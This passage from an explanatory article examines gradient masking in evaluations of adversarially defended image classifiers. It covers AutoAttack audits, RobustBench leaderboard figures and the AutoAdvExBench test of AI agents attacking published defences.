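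Results for each attack in the suite help to distinguish masking from poor tuning. In seven of the 13 large drops, self-tuning PGD with cross-entropy brought accuracy at most 0.6 points below the original evaluation, so tuning alone did little. Switching to the DLR loss then lowered accuracy by between 14 and 89 points. The DLR attack also targeted up to nine wrong classes in turn, so the loss wasn't the only change, but a masked cross-entropy gradient is the most likely explanation.

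In four other cases, self-tuning PGD with cross-entropy produced at least three-quarters of the drop by itself, so the gradient was useful and the original attack had been weak. The last two cases are k-winners-take-all, which is known to mask gradients, and a digit classifier where both tuning and the loss mattered. Masking therefore seems to have greatly inflated the claims for eight or nine of the 49 models.

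Two defences in Tramèr and colleagues' survey can be used to check this method. An ensemble-diversity network had a claimed accuracy of 30.4%, but self-tuning PGD with cross-entropy reduced it to 0.18%, which confirms that the attack could use the network's gradients. The same attack left a network with Max-Mahalanobis training at 89.48% accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced it to 0%.

A masked gradient doesn't always lead to an inflated claim. Cross-entropy PGD hardly worked on the network whose logits Croce and Hein rescaled, but the network's developers had evidently used a better test. They claimed a robust accuracy of only 43.17%, close to the 40.22% measured with AutoAttack.

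Models with standard adversarial training mostly kept their measured robustness. The network from Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the survey, which also used extra training data, fell from 62.5% to 59.53%. But five of the 13 large drops were in variants of adversarial training, including Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation. These five models lost 23 to 40 points but still kept between 27% and 37%, while six of the other eight fell to about 1% or less.

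Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences. Accuracy was lower than claimed in all nine, and more than 10 points lower in seven. The true drops may be larger, because AutoAttack has done poorly against several other randomised defences.

### RobustBench in 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, none newer than 2024. The best, a large network adversarially trained partly on 300 million synthetic images, had 73.71% accuracy under attack with a budget of 8/255. The network from Mądry and colleagues was still at 44.04%, the figure Croce and Hein had measured six years earlier. This is good evidence that the robustness from adversarial training is real, at least for the kind of change used in training. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still scales poorly to large models, gives little protection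 against other kinds of change and lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has measured with a different attack. For four of the 98 models, this is more than one percentage point below the AutoAttack result. One is k-winners-take-all. The other three, and one model on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, add a component to a network that was already robust.

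| Added component | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every addition seemed to help under AutoAttack, but a better attack removed the whole gain in each case. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, which probably flattens the gradient, and BPDA overcame this defence. Against the neural ODE, the better attack combined AutoAttack with adversarial examples from the original network. The additions may not have made the networks worse, because the original networks didn't face the same tailored attacks. The first row is the model that Bunzel found most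 robust on CIFAR-10, so a few points of masking can change the ranking.

For the other 94 models, the two figures are within 0.4 points of each other, perhaps only because few people have tried another attack on them.

RobustBench can't show how common masking is among defences in general, because its rules exclude the designs most likely to cause it. Croce and colleagues accept that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but they consider reliable measurements more important than including every kind of defence.

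### Can a bigger suite replace the auditor?

Gradient masking can also defeat individual attacks in an automated suite. On at least one of Croce and Hein's models, cross-entropy PGD left accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did. The largest gap was 70 points for the Square Attack, 59 for the attack that seeks the smallest change to the input, and less than 12 for PGD with the DLR loss. Combining the attacks helps because they fail on different models. *Auto-ART* (2026) presents a suite of more than 50 attacks that moves on to stronger ones as needed.

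Tramèr and colleagues doubt that any fixed suite of attacks can be enough, because someone can always build a weak defence that stops a particular attack. They report that AutoAttack only partly broke two defences they had broken completely. Nasr and colleagues recall that the most effective way to attack most image defences was for a person to write and run an attack designed for each one.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. They selected 211 varied defences with public code from an initial set of 612,495 research papers. They got only 46 of these to run, which gave them 51 implementations, and added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. They counted a defence as broken if an agent reduced its accuracy to less than half of its level without an attack.

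The best agent on the published code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. It also broke 13 of the 24 simplified ones, while an agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18. AI agents have become much more capable since these tests, so the results are weak evidence of what current agents could do.

The best agent got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form, computed a gradient for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and made PGD work on 11. Gradient problems therefore stopped it on 20 of the 31 defences that it could run. Some of these 20 defences may not have masked their gradients, since the agent sometimes caused the problem itself. In one case, it replaced the gradient of a non-differentiable defence with the sum of the input pixels. The 40 unbroken defences aren't necessarily robust either, since the agent never got half of them to run.

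### How the choice of defences affects the count

Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they tested, while robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points for only 13 of Croce and Hein's 49 models. Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of defences. Tramèr and colleagues picked only one defence for each idea, so their sample included few of the many similar versions of adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues limited such versions for the same reason. Croce and Hein included many of them, and they tend to withstand attack.

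Tramèr and colleagues avoided one source of selection bias by choosing the defences before attacking them and reporting every result. The literature as a whole is more prone to this bias. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers rarely regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so papers tend to report a new kind of failure that affects many defences. An audit in which most defences survived would probably be harder to publish.

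Missing code also limits what auditors can test. Several developers didn't answer Croce and Hein or couldn't supply a model. Carlini and colleagues found 211 defences but couldn't get most of them to run after a few hours of work, often because they needed outdated software. Nobody knows whether these defences are weaker than the ones that were audited.

Auditors also mean different things by a broken defence. Mixup inference counts as a failure because its accuracy under attack fell to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% of the same network without it. That network was adversarially trained and was still substantially robust. Under Carlini and colleagues' rule, accuracy under attack is compared with accuracy without an attack, whatever the developers claimed. One model that Croce and Hein tested labels 78.91% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its developers claimed 37.40% accuracy under attack,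 and AutoAttack reduced it to 34.95%. The claim was nearly right, but the rule would still count the model as broken.

Counts of defences that mask gradients are less certain than counts of defences that fail, because a successful attack doesn't show why the earlier one failed and, as Popovic and colleagues pointed out, the usual warning signs miss some cases. Changing only the loss or the step size gives better evidence of the cause, but most auditors change several things at once because they are trying to break the defence.
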